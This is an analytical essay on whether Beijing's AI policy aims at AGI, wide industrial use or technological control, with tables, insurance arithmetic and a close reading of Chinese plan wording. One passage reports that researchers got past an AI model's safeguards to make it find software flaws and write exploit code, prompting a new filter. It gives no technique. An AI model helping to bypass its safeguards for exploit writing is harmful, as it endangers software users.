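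The labour shortage is also hard to reconcile with youth unemployment, which VandeHei puts at 19% for September 2026. Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, doubts that a shrinking workforce will absorb the people AI displaces, because AI threatens junior office jobs more than carpentry or electrical work. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he adds that the richest cities depend on migrants without local residency rights, so officials there have little formal responsibility for migrants who lose their jobs. The State Council did ask for assessments of the risk to employment. Singer worries in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that AI+ could succeed quickly enough to cause unrest.

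### Efficiency, adoption and robots

A month before his testimony, Chan made a broader argument in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He wrote that American companies are betting on scale and AGI, and that Chinese companies also build strong general models but compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical integration.

Efficiency means getting more out of few chips. Many Chinese developers use "mixture-of-experts" designs, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces the computation a model needs to relate each word to the rest of a long text. Alibaba and Moonshot AI store their models' numbers less precisely, a technique called quantization that can halve the memory Alibaba's Qwen models need. Some of the Chinese models' performance may have come from American models. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude,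 accused three Chinese laboratories of training their models on Claude's answers at large scale. Chan thinks this explains only part of their progress, since the laboratories have also published real innovations.

The leading Chinese companies mostly give their models away and charge for cloud services and support. By early 2026, developers had downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model, for its customer-service agent.

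Chan thinks physical integration is the area that best fits China's strengths. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself, although such phones have had trouble accessing WeChat and other major apps. Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad. Chan testified that the robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO were testing humanoids on their assembly lines. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

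Chan attributes this pattern to both scarce compute and government policy. Any laboratory with too few chips would work on efficiency, even one racing towards AGI. The state's decision to fund robots is better evidence of what Beijing wants, but the motive could still be mixed, since Zhu Songchun and the developers in Wuhan regard embodied AI as a route to general intelligence.

Chen and Meg Rithmire, a professor at Harvard Business School, looked more closely at how the state funds AI. In an April 2026 working paper, summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, they call China's strategy "diffusion-forward" because it prioritises spreading AI through factories and other physical industries. They write that "AI was not imagined as an end in itself." Better models still matter in this strategy, but chiefly for what industry can do with them.

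They call the system behind it the "investor-state". Central and local governments own more than 2,000 guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. In Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, the government invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local supply chain. UBTECH also gained land and industrial customers nearby. Its plant there reportedly produced its first Walker S2 humanoid in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* finds that, across the industry, the sources and terms of state money now "disproportionately determine what gets built".

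Humanoid robots cannot yet replace workers one for one. Chen said in the interview that their hands still cannot match human dexterity, and that models trained on text are poor at judging distance or predicting how objects will move. He expects these problems to take another five to ten years to solve, if the industry solves them at all. If it does, he thinks humanoids could follow electric cars and solar panels into overcapacity, falling prices and trade disputes.

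### The sceptic's case against an AGI race

An early 2025 essay in ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a "believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "skeptic". The skeptic judges Beijing by its projects rather than its slogans. Its much-advertised AI "megaproject" after 2017 had only about $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects. When the industry ministry made 通用人工智能 (general AI) a funding topic in 2023, it listed the term beside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the computing centres it had in mind would have had just 1,024 chips each. Provincial plans for general AI were largely about healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars.

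Those who think Beijing is racing to build AGI argue that DeepSeek changed the leaders' minds, since its founder met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of its breakthrough. Sceptics answer that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that Li's 2025 work report promised wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones but did not mention AGI. They also argue that a government in a race would not have made Baidu wait months for approval to release its ERNIE chatbot to the public after showing it in March 2023.

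The disagreement about chips is the hardest to settle. The believer argues that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies have, if export controls did not stop it. The sceptic points to estimates that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several such clusters, but spread them across many small centres that were often partly idle. The sceptic thinks China lacked investors who believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together. However, the chips varied in quality and were scattered across centres with different owners, so even a government that wanted to combine them would find it hard.

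ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It called this a snapshot and said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a new tone in public statements, would change this assessment.

ChinaTalk's verdict is also narrower than people sometimes make it. It addressed whether China was racing, which it tied to a belief that AGI would probably arrive within years rather than decades. A government that isn't racing in this sense could still want AGI eventually, which is closer to what the Jamestown Foundation claims. Among later events, AI+ fits the sceptic's account, while the 2026 five-year plan's reference to general AI fits the believer's.

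### Whether wide use and frontier research compete

The Jamestown Foundation replies that Beijing can pursue both AGI and applications because each helps the other. The AI+ document gives this some support. In it, the State Council put science first among six fields and asked for basic AI theory, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. It also expected demand for new applications to prompt scientific breakthroughs. In October 2026, People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* featured Zhu Songchun, the country's best-known advocate of AGI, as the host of a programme on AI+, so he now helps to promote the applications campaign.

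Chen agrees with much of this. He told his interviewer that he does not see AGI and diffusion as contradictory, and that frontier models are arguably the most important influence on everything that follows. But he argues that a breakthrough does not spread by itself, and that a country also needs suppliers, investors and factories willing to experiment.

Still, a chip training a frontier model cannot serve a hospital at the same time, and how much the hospital later gains from the better model depends on what had been limiting its use of AI. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that the limits of large models are not the main obstacles in manufacturing. Factories need reliable systems and good data, their production lines differ, and the projects cost too much. A more intelligent model would do little to solve most of these problems. Humanoid robots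 could benefit more, because better models of the physical world could remove one of their worst problems. Frontier research and wide use therefore support each other in some industries and compete for resources in others.

### Why replace foreign technology that works?

The applications view has the most trouble explaining Beijing's push for self-reliance. If Beijing wanted only to spread AI through the economy, it would let hospitals and factories buy whatever worked best for the price. Chan himself describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly the whole chip supply chain Chinese. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. The ministries' plan for AI in manufacturing, in CSET's translation, sets a 2027 goal for the security of core AI technologies as well as goals for their use. The state has also supported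 Chinese AI models, even though Chinese companies could have built many of their applications on Llama, the American company Meta's free model and once the industry standard.

Supporters of the view can answer that self-reliance protects China against being cut off by a foreign supplier. A cutoff does more damage the more an economy depends on AI, so if AI+ succeeds, relying on American chips becomes more dangerous. Chen says the American controls created an acute "sense of urgency" among Chinese competitors, who concluded that they had to build their own technology or lose. Chipmaking is also a large industry that any government might want for its own sake.

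Insurance explains why Beijing would subsidise Chinese chips, but it explains less well why Beijing would turn away foreign chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that cared only about applications could buy those chips while they were available and build up its own suppliers at the same time. Beijing may have decided that Chinese chipmakers will not improve without guaranteed customers. If so, it is asking AI users to accept slower or more expensive computing now for the sake of independence later, and is putting control of the supply ahead of applications.

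## The view that Beijing wants control of the technology, and how this differs from relying on foreign AI

In the third view of Chinese strategy, the government turns away good foreign chips because it wants control of the technology. Chinese leaders want to be sure that no foreign government can cut off their access to AI. They can pursue this goal without deciding whether AGI is coming, because the chips and engineers that China would use to pursue AGI, along with its electricity, will serve factories and hospitals if AGI doesn't arrive.

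### Self-reliance without a forecast

Rebecca Arcesati comes close to this view in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary written for MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, shortly before the legislature approved the 2026 plan. She disagrees with supporters of American chip sales who argue that the sales will keep China dependent on Nvidia. She thinks self-reliance is still "Beijing's top goal", which may explain why Xi showed little enthusiasm when Washington allowed sales of the H200. She expected Beijing to let in foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while Huawei and other Chinese makers caught up. But she also expected AI+ to guide AI policy under the plan, so her commentary supports the applications view too. It offers little support for the AGI view, since she contrasts China's focus on spreading AI with the American "quest for superintelligence".

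The plan is much more cautious about general AI than about chips, which is also consistent with a government keeping its options open. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* offers two explanations for the plan's use of the word "explore" for general AI. Beijing may doubt that scaling up today's models is the only route to more general AI, or it may not want to tie national strategy to a concept that experts still dispute. However, the cautious wording is better evidence of Beijing's confidence than of its desires, because a government can badly want a technology and still be unsure how to develop it.

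In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) describes how a state can prepare for AI without choosing its final form. She calls the method "infrastructural statecraft", in which the state builds the layers that AI needs and companies compete on top of them. The official slogan is that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Planners treat data centres and power stations as one kind of infrastructure, so they build wind farms, nuclear plants and long-distance power lines together with computing hubs. A national project that began in 2022 moves computing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. State-linked data centres give Chinese chipmakers a minimum level of demand, and universities receive quotas and money to train AI specialists.

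Under this arrangement, officials do not have to decide whether Alibaba or DeepSeek has the better model, or whether Zhu Songchun is right that general AI needs little data, because whoever succeeds will need electricity, chips and trained people. Yu did not set out to explain Beijing's motives, though, and deliberately avoided relying on the geopolitical debate. Fear of a cut-off gives Beijing a strong reason to make chips, but it explains the energy layer much less well. No foreign supplier could switch off China's electricity, and Yu puts the country's energy capacity at twice that of the United States. Beijing would want cheap power for AI under any of the three views.

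### When it pays to build at home

The case for control resembles the case for buying insurance, and simple arithmetic shows when the insurance is worth its price. Let *c* be the extra cost of domestic supply compared with buying abroad. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off and *L* the loss it would cause to a country with no supply of its own. Domestic supply will rarely be good enough to prevent the whole loss, so let *r* be the share that it saves. Building at home then pays when

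p × r × L > c.

The table shows how a state's choice changes with its beliefs when c = 20 and r = 0.6, with any sums of money in billions of dollars. All the numbers, including those in the table, are invented.

| What the state believes | p | Expected L | Gain (p × r × L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off is unlikely and AI will stay much as it is | 0.2 | 100 | 12 | Buy abroad |
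| A cut-off is as likely as not | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | Build |
| A cut-off is unlikely, but there is a 10% chance of general AI, which would raise L to 1,000 | 0.2 | 190 | 22.8 | Build |
| A cut-off is unlikely, but the economy will come to depend on AI twice as much | 0.2 | 200 | 24 | Build |

The expected loss of 190 in the third row is 90% of 100 plus 10% of 1,000. A state with ordinary expectations of AI would start building once the chance of a cut-off passed one in three. If the chance of a cut-off stayed at 0.2, the state would build once it put the chance of AGI above about 7%. Its leaders could therefore think AGI very unlikely and still spend the money because of that small chance.

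Fear of a cut-off, belief in AGI and, as the last row shows, success in spreading AI through the economy can thus all lead to the same spending. An analyst cannot infer Beijing's reason from its heavy spending on domestic chips alone.

The quality of what a state builds is more informative. In the third row, domestic supply saves 60% of the loss even if general AI arrives. But if the leading country used general AI to pull further ahead, a second-rate domestic system might save only 20% of the much larger loss. The gain would then be 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000), or 14.8, and the state would be better off buying abroad unless it could build models close to the frontier. A state that believes in AGI therefore has a reason to aim for the best models in the world, while a state that fears only a cut-off can stop at models that are good enough.

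The insurance argument is also weaker for models than for chips. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, whatever its maker or Washington later decides. The copy will become outdated, but it offers inexpensive protection for a year or two. Chips wear out and cannot be downloaded. A government that wanted only insurance would spend most of its money on chips and chipmaking equipment and keep copies of good foreign models. It would have much less reason to fund work on new theories of intelligence, which China's main research funder has supported.

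A state might also want its own models because it cares what answers they give. GPT-4, an American model, described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea, which contradicted the South Korean government's position. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that this answer prompted South Korean efforts to develop national models. China's leaders censor political speech, so they have at least as strong a reason to want control. This motive is separate from insurance against losing access to foreign AI, because a foreign model can give unwelcome answers even while it remains available.

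The chance of a cut-off, *p*, can also depend on what the state does. Once a country can make its own chips, a foreign government gains less by withholding them and may stop trying. But it may also impose controls early, before the country has finished building that capacity. China's experience with Huawei and the 2022 chip rules gave its leaders reason to assume a high *p* whatever they did.

### Governments that mainly use foreign AI

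Most governments don't have a market like China's or a similar dispute with the United States, and they rely much more on other countries' AI. Singapore, Austria and the Gulf monarchies have each made some effort to reduce this dependence.

| | Chips | Models | Data | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Chinese where possible, foreign for some advanced work | Its own, many of them open-weight | Plans to make more data available for training | Universities, state institutes and companies, including work on basic theory |
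| Singapore | Imported | Mainly foreign, plus its own SEA-LION models | Southeast Asian language data for SEA-LION | Local work alongside foreign laboratories' offices |
| Austria | Imported, often through American cloud companies | Mainly foreign | European projects to keep data in Europe | Joint research with other EU members |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Imported | Arabic models alongside foreign ones | National clouds, some with foreign partners | State-backed companies and foreign partnerships |

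Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia that handles Indonesian languages better than leading corporate models, according to Yew and colleagues. Some versions start from open-weight models released by Google, Meta or Alibaba, so Singapore pays for the last stage of training and leaves the most expensive stage to others. It could hardly afford to do otherwise, since a $6 billion project would cost about $1,000 per person in Singapore but only about $4 per person in China. Much of the difference between the two countries' strategies may therefore come from size, and would exist even if both governments held the same opinion of AGI.

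Companies in Singapore, however, now need American licences to import advanced AI chips. The US Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November 2026, and it also covers Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Singapore was not the main target. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Washington wanted to stop China from obtaining the chips through third countries or using them remotely in foreign data centres.

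Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, responded by promising to work for "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, and welcomed the activities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set up in the country. OpenAI opened an applied AI laboratory there in May. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that Anthropic opened an office in October and signed an agreement with the ministry to hold technical exchanges on the safety and security of its models. In the worked example's terms, Singapore is mostly trying to lower *p* by being a trusted customer, while China is trying to raise *r*, the share of the loss that its own supply would save. Singapore's method costs far less, but Washington can undo it with a new rule.

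The Gulf states have more money and have built more. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN, which develops Arabic models for regional and global markets. The United Arab Emirates wants to run the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027, on a national cloud it is developing with Microsoft and the local company Core42. These projects give the two states more control over where their data is stored and how well AI handles Arabic. Both states still need imported chips, since American companies design most advanced AI chips and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them.

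Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, treat independence as a matter of degree. They divide it into data, compute, models and "norms", meaning a country's languages and values. In their formula, control over models depends partly on direct spending and partly on the data score multiplied by the compute score, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If a country scores 0.8 on both, the product is 0.64. If its compute score falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, even though its data score hasn't changed. A state that wants control therefore has a reason to build every layer at once, as Yu says China does.

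They also ask how open such a state should be to foreign technology and research. Openness, *O*, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for full participation in international networks. The benefits of openness grow more slowly as it increases, while each further step adds the same amount of exposure to foreign pressure. The state should open up until the two balance, which in their model happens at

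O = (1 − α)g / (λe) − 1/k.

Here α is the weight the state puts on independence, *g* is the size of the benefits from openness, *k* sets how quickly those benefits level off, λ is the state's sensitivity to risk, and *e* (*p* in Singh and Sengupta's notation) is the harm from each unit of exposure. A state that cares more about independence or fears exposure more should be less open, but it should isolate itself completely only if even the first step towards openness would do more harm than good. Singh and Sengupta conclude that Saudi Arabia and the UAE should stay partly open, with safeguards.

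In this model, China's mixture of Chinese and foreign chips is an ordinary compromise by a state with a high α and a high λ. The model does little to explain why those values are high. It also treats the cost of exposure as smooth, which poorly describes a supplier that is reliable until it suddenly stops supplying, and it omits a rival that might respond by closing its own market.

Yew and colleagues are more suspicious of independence that a government buys from a foreign company. Companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, and Nvidia promotes national AI projects built around its own chips. Yew and colleagues compare these arrangements to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, in which Middle Eastern governments kept formal sovereignty but gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land that held oil, and with them much of the practical control. They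 concede that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came for a resource that was already in the ground, while AI companies offer to supply one. It still identifies a real difference between China and the Gulf, where a data centre in Riyadh full of Nvidia chips is under Saudi law but depends on US government approval for further shipments.

### The American cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to AI models themselves, and for nearly three weeks other governments could see what depending on American AI might mean. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model but had fewer safeguards, and it went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

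Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described it as Washington's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

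Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the two models down for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. The government restored access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

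Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with Washington on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions on its models if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request.

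The European Commission objected quickly, saying on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). A spokesman called the episode another example of why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch".

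Austria responded to the American restrictions on AI access by urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving some servers or offices to Europe would not have prevented the June cut-off, because the order applied to an American company and to foreign users wherever they were. Europe would need the company itself, including its models and the people who train them, to be beyond the reach of American export law, which Washington would be unlikely to allow.

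In The Straits Times' *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026), the Singapore-based AI researcher Roy Ka-Wei Lee used the cut-off to argue that a country can use AI widely and still be vulnerable. He imagined a bank customer abroad whose AI assistant stops working halfway through checking a suspicious payment. The damage was probably much smaller than his example suggests. Customers had used Fable for only three days, so few could have built essential services on it, and they could return to older models. The episode gave foreign governments good evidence that *p* is above zero even for American allies, but almost none about the size of *L* if Washington cut off every American model for a year.

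It also provided weak evidence about *r*. When Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration of an attack. This does not show that Kimi is equal to Fable, because the tasks were fairly routine and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model had posed no special danger. But a customer who had lost access to Fable could have used a Chinese model for that kind of work.

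China lost little directly, because Anthropic did not offer its models there. But Tan (2026) reports in *China wants the world to use its AI* that Chinese officials were watching the American restrictions closely and feared that others could use models such as Mythos to find weaknesses in software or otherwise act against Chinese interests. Domestic chips and adequate domestic models would not remove this danger, because China would need a model about as good as the attacker's to find the weaknesses first. Security is therefore a reason to pursue frontier AI even for leaders who have no interest in AGI.

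### Observations that would separate the three views

The three motives can lead to the same budget, so the best evidence of motive comes from choices where they conflict. Four kinds of choice are fairly easy to observe.

| What Beijing does | If it wants AGI above all | If it wants applications above all | If it wants control above all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips for training | Buys the best chips on sale for its largest training runs | Buys whatever gives users the best value | Limits imports even when this slows training |
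| Pooling compute | Gathers chips for a few very large training runs | Spreads chips among regions and industries | Cares more about who made the chips than how many are in one place |
| Official timelines | Sets dates or milestones for general AI | Sets dates for the spread of AI | Sets dates for replacing foreign suppliers |
| Access for foreigners | Keeps its strongest models at home | Leaves models open to win users and customers | Keeps the power to decide who gets what |

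China's decisions about foreign chips reveal most about its priorities when Washington is willing to sell them. A government that expected AGI within a few years would find it hard to refuse chips that could speed up its best laboratories, since keeping the money for domestic chipmakers would help little if a rival built AGI first. A government that expected AGI in twenty years might refuse them, because it would have time to build its own industry. If officials limit imports but let a few leading laboratories buy foreign chips, they probably value frontier training, whereas refusing those laboratories too would indicate that they put control first. The compromise that Arcesati expected, with foreign chips used for the more advanced tasks, fits both the AGI view and the control view.

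If the state overrode the many owners of China's chips to make one training run possible, that would be strong evidence of an interest in frontier models. The size of a computing centre is weaker evidence. A very large centre can be used to answer questions from millions of users rather than to train a new model, and China's western hubs may be large mainly because land and electricity are cheap there. Chinese laboratories also need more chips than American ones for the same job if each chip is slower. An observer would want to know how fast the connections between the chips are, who decides how the chips are used, and how much of the chips' time goes to a single model.

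An official date for general AI, with a budget and a responsible agency, would be stronger evidence for the AGI view than any speech so far. The lack of one would be weaker evidence against it, because the Chinese government did not publish a timetable for its atomic bomb, and the secretive Central Science and Technology Commission might not publish one for AGI. Dates for applications are also easy to announce, as AI+ showed.

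Closing models to foreigners is the hardest of the four to interpret. Tan cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that regulators had talked to Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones. Such limits would be evidence against a pure applications strategy, because Chinese companies win foreign developers by giving models away. But Beijing could have several reasons for them, including fear that rivals would copy a step towards AGI, concern about cyberattacks, or a wish for the same leverage that Washington showed in June. The details of a rule would help show which reason applied. A limit on any model above a certain level of ability would suggest that officials see the capability itself as a national asset. Licences that depended on the buyer's country and applied equally to weaker and stronger models would look more like a tool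 of control.

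## What Chinese policy documents say about AGI

None of China's main national AI documents sets a date or budget for general AI. Several use the term 通用人工智能 (general AI), but they differ widely in rank and in the steps they set out for officials.

| Date | Document | Rank | Wording on general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council plan for all provinces and ministries | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven mathematical models and theory of general AI") |
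| April 2023 | Readout of a Politburo meeting | Political direction from the Party leadership, without legal force | 重视通用人工智能发展 ("attach importance to the development of general AI") |
| May 2023 | Beijing's measures on general AI | City policy | 探索通用人工智能新路径 ("explore new paths to general AI") |
| Mid-2023 | *People's Daily* article | Explanation in the Party's main newspaper | Contrasts 通用人工智能 with specialised AI |
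| April 2025 | Shanghai's notice on general AI | Notice from a city agency | Names five branches of general AI |
| August 2025 | AI+ opinions | State Council policy for all provinces and ministries | None |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | National plan approved by the legislature | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI") |

### From the 2017 plan to AI+

The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) went to every provincial government and ministry as Document No. 35 of that year. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls it a seminal document. General AI has a minor place in the plan, at the end of an entry on big-data intelligence in a list of basic research subjects. The plan's headline goal, according to ChinaTalk, was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, which did not require any particular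 kind of AI.

The Jamestown Foundation also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力) as support for its view. In machine learning, a model generalises well if it works on data it was not trained on. Even a spam filter needs this ability, so the phrase is poor evidence that the State Council had AGI in mind.

The Politburo adopted the term on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. It told officials to attach importance to the development of general AI, foster an innovation ecosystem and guard against risks. This was one of the Politburo's regular meetings on the economy, which officials follow closely for changes in policy, although aisafetychina describes it as a study session. General AI had moved from a list of research topics to the top leadership's agenda, but it took up only one sentence of a long readout.

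Beijing's city government published its measures within four weeks. According to the Jamestown Foundation, it planned to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training datasets and fund research on the algorithms behind large models. It also wanted to build platforms for evaluating general AI and to apply the technology in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. The "new paths" were embodied and brain-inspired systems, which the city treated as possible alternatives to large models. But one heading in the measures refers to 大模型等通用人工智能技术 ("large models and other general AI technologies"), so officials were using the term both for technology that companies already sold and for technology that researchers had not yet developed.

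The *People's Daily* article appeared a couple of months after the Politburo meeting and referred to it directly. According to ChinaTalk, the article distinguished specialised AI, which does one kind of task, from general-purpose AI, which can do several, and described general-purpose AI as still in its "early stages". An article in the Party's newspaper has no legal force, but local officials who had to act on the Politburo's sentence had little other guidance on what it meant.

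In April 2025, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission issued a notice about general AI that covered embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation translates part of its title as "Challenge and Leadership", which probably refers to the open competitions in which Chinese agencies publish a technical problem and let teams bid to solve it. Such a notice can direct money to local laboratories, but it doesn't bind anyone outside the city.

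The State Council issued its AI+ opinions in August 2025 as Document No. 11, in the same series as the 2017 plan and to the same recipients. The opinions do not use the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). The omission is significant because they cover basic theory and new model architectures, an obvious place to mention it. They call for work on several technical routes without specifying what those routes should achieve.

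### Which national document used the term first

The State Council's 2017 plan used the same term for AGI, 通用人工智能, as the 2026 plan. Trivium China called the clause in the 2026 plan "the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document", and aisafetychina called it the first in such a document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023. Both overlook the 2017 plan. Trivium China's claim would be true only if the term had meant something different in 2017, which neither organization argues.

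The 2026 plan is the first five-year plan to use the term "general AI". It is also the first of the national plans discussed here to make developing general AI a task, whereas the 2017 plan listed only the mathematics and theory behind it. But the change since the previous five-year plan may be weak evidence of the leaders' ambitions. As DigiChina points out, the 2026 plan is the first since the current kind of AI became popular. When officials wrote the plan for 2021–2025, ChatGPT did not exist and few governments had a policy on general AI.

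### "Artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI"

通用 (*tongyong*) means "general" or "for general use", and 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*) means "artificial intelligence". Read word by word, the phrase is closer to "general AI" than to "artificial general intelligence", and nothing in it refers to human ability. The 2026 plan uses 通用 in this ordinary sense in its passage on quantum technology, which pairs a 通用 quantum computer with a 专用, or specialised, one. EUCLERA translates the pair as "universal" and "specialized". A universal quantum computer is one that can run many kinds of program.

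One article denies that the State Council made building AGI a goal in 2017, and argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation. A reader cited it in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion of the AGI clause in the 2026 plan. The article is right about the goal even if its translation is wrong, because a government can fund research on the theory of AGI without aiming to build it.

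The *People's Daily* article and the heading in Beijing's measures also support translating 通用 as "general-purpose", but this translation fits the 2026 plan less well. If 通用人工智能 meant only AI that can handle many kinds of task, China already had it in 2026 and would have had little reason to explore paths towards it. The next sentence of the plan's Chinese text also has a separate term for existing systems of this kind, 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models"), which officials are to "promote" alongside specialised models for particular industries. The drafters thus used a different term and a more tentative verb for general AI than for the models that companies sell now.

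The term has also been used officially in its stronger sense. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works only on AGI, has 通用人工智能 in its Chinese name. Alibaba's Eddie Wu, however, used the Latin letters "AGI" when he declared it a certainty. The plan puts "REITs" after the Chinese for real estate investment trusts and "HPV" after the name of the virus, but it does not put "AGI" after 通用人工智能. This is slight evidence that its drafters saw no need to tie the term to the foreign concept.

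In the 2026 plan, the term most likely means AI considerably more general than today's models, with no fixed standard for how general it must be. "General AI" conveys this better than either of the usual translations. On this reading, the state has declared an interest in going beyond current models but has not adopted human-level ability as its target.

### What else the five-year plan contains on AI

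The full sentence is 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径, which means that officials should encourage innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence, swarm intelligence and other technologies, and explore development paths for general AI. Multimodal AI handles images and sound as well as text, and swarm intelligence comes from many simple machines that work together. The four technologies may be examples of the development paths. Beijing's 2023 measures also described embodied AI as a path to general AI, and Shanghai's 2025 list included both embodied and group intelligence. If so, officials are supposed to support several technical approaches at once, and the clause would be hard to cite as authority for one enormous training run.

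The drafters took much of the plan's AI material from AI+. aisafetychina found many nearly identical formulations, and the plan's section on models repeats what AI+ says about training models more efficiently and evaluating what they can do. The clause on general AI has no counterpart in AI+, so someone chose to add it within seven months of AI+. That makes it hard to dismiss as a stock phrase copied from one document to the next.

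Another passage, which neither Trivium China nor aisafetychina discusses, uses a stronger verb, "build". In a box on frontier science, the entry on brain research ends with 构建类脑通用智能系统, which EUCLERA translates as "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The equivalent entry in the plan for 2021–2025 ended with brain-inspired computing and technology for linking brains with machines, so the ambition has grown. But the box lists long-term projects that the state wants scientists to work on, including nuclear fusion, the manufacture of human organs and a research station on the Moon, so an entry there does not mean that officials expect success by 2030. The box's entry on AI covers chips, basic software, model architectures, interpretable algorithms and safety technology, but does not mention general intelligence.

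The table below shows how many Chinese characters the plan devotes to each subject, excluding headings and punctuation.

| Subject | Main passages | Characters | What officials are to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | One clause in the section on models | 12 | Explore paths |
| Chips | Entry on integrated circuits; clause on AI chips | About 110 | Improve advanced manufacturing; develop equipment, processors and memory |
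| Regulation and safety | One section of the chapter on governance | About 230 | Improve laws, algorithm registration, safety assessment and emergency response |
| Computing centres | One section of the chapter on compute, models and data | About 240 | Expand national hubs; make computing cheaper for small firms |
| Applications | A whole chapter and its box on AI+ | About 1,200 | Spread AI through science, industry, consumption, services and government |

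Applications get about a hundred times as much space as general AI, which fits the view that Beijing cares most about putting AI to use. According to aisafetychina, the head of the planning ministry, Zheng Shanjie, repeated a forecast in March 2026 that also fits this view, that the output of AI-related industries will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. No official gave a comparable figure for progress towards general AI.

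Length is only a rough guide to priorities, though. The list of applications is long because they involve dozens of ministries and industries, each of which wants to see its own work in the plan. Chips get less than a tenth of the space but much stronger wording, since they are among the bottlenecks for which the plan authorises "unconventional measures". Trivium China found a partial explanation of that phrase in an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Party's main training school. The article called for new ways of organising work and new policy tools, and cited American and European chip laws, with their large subsidies and local production requirements, as examples of unconventional means.

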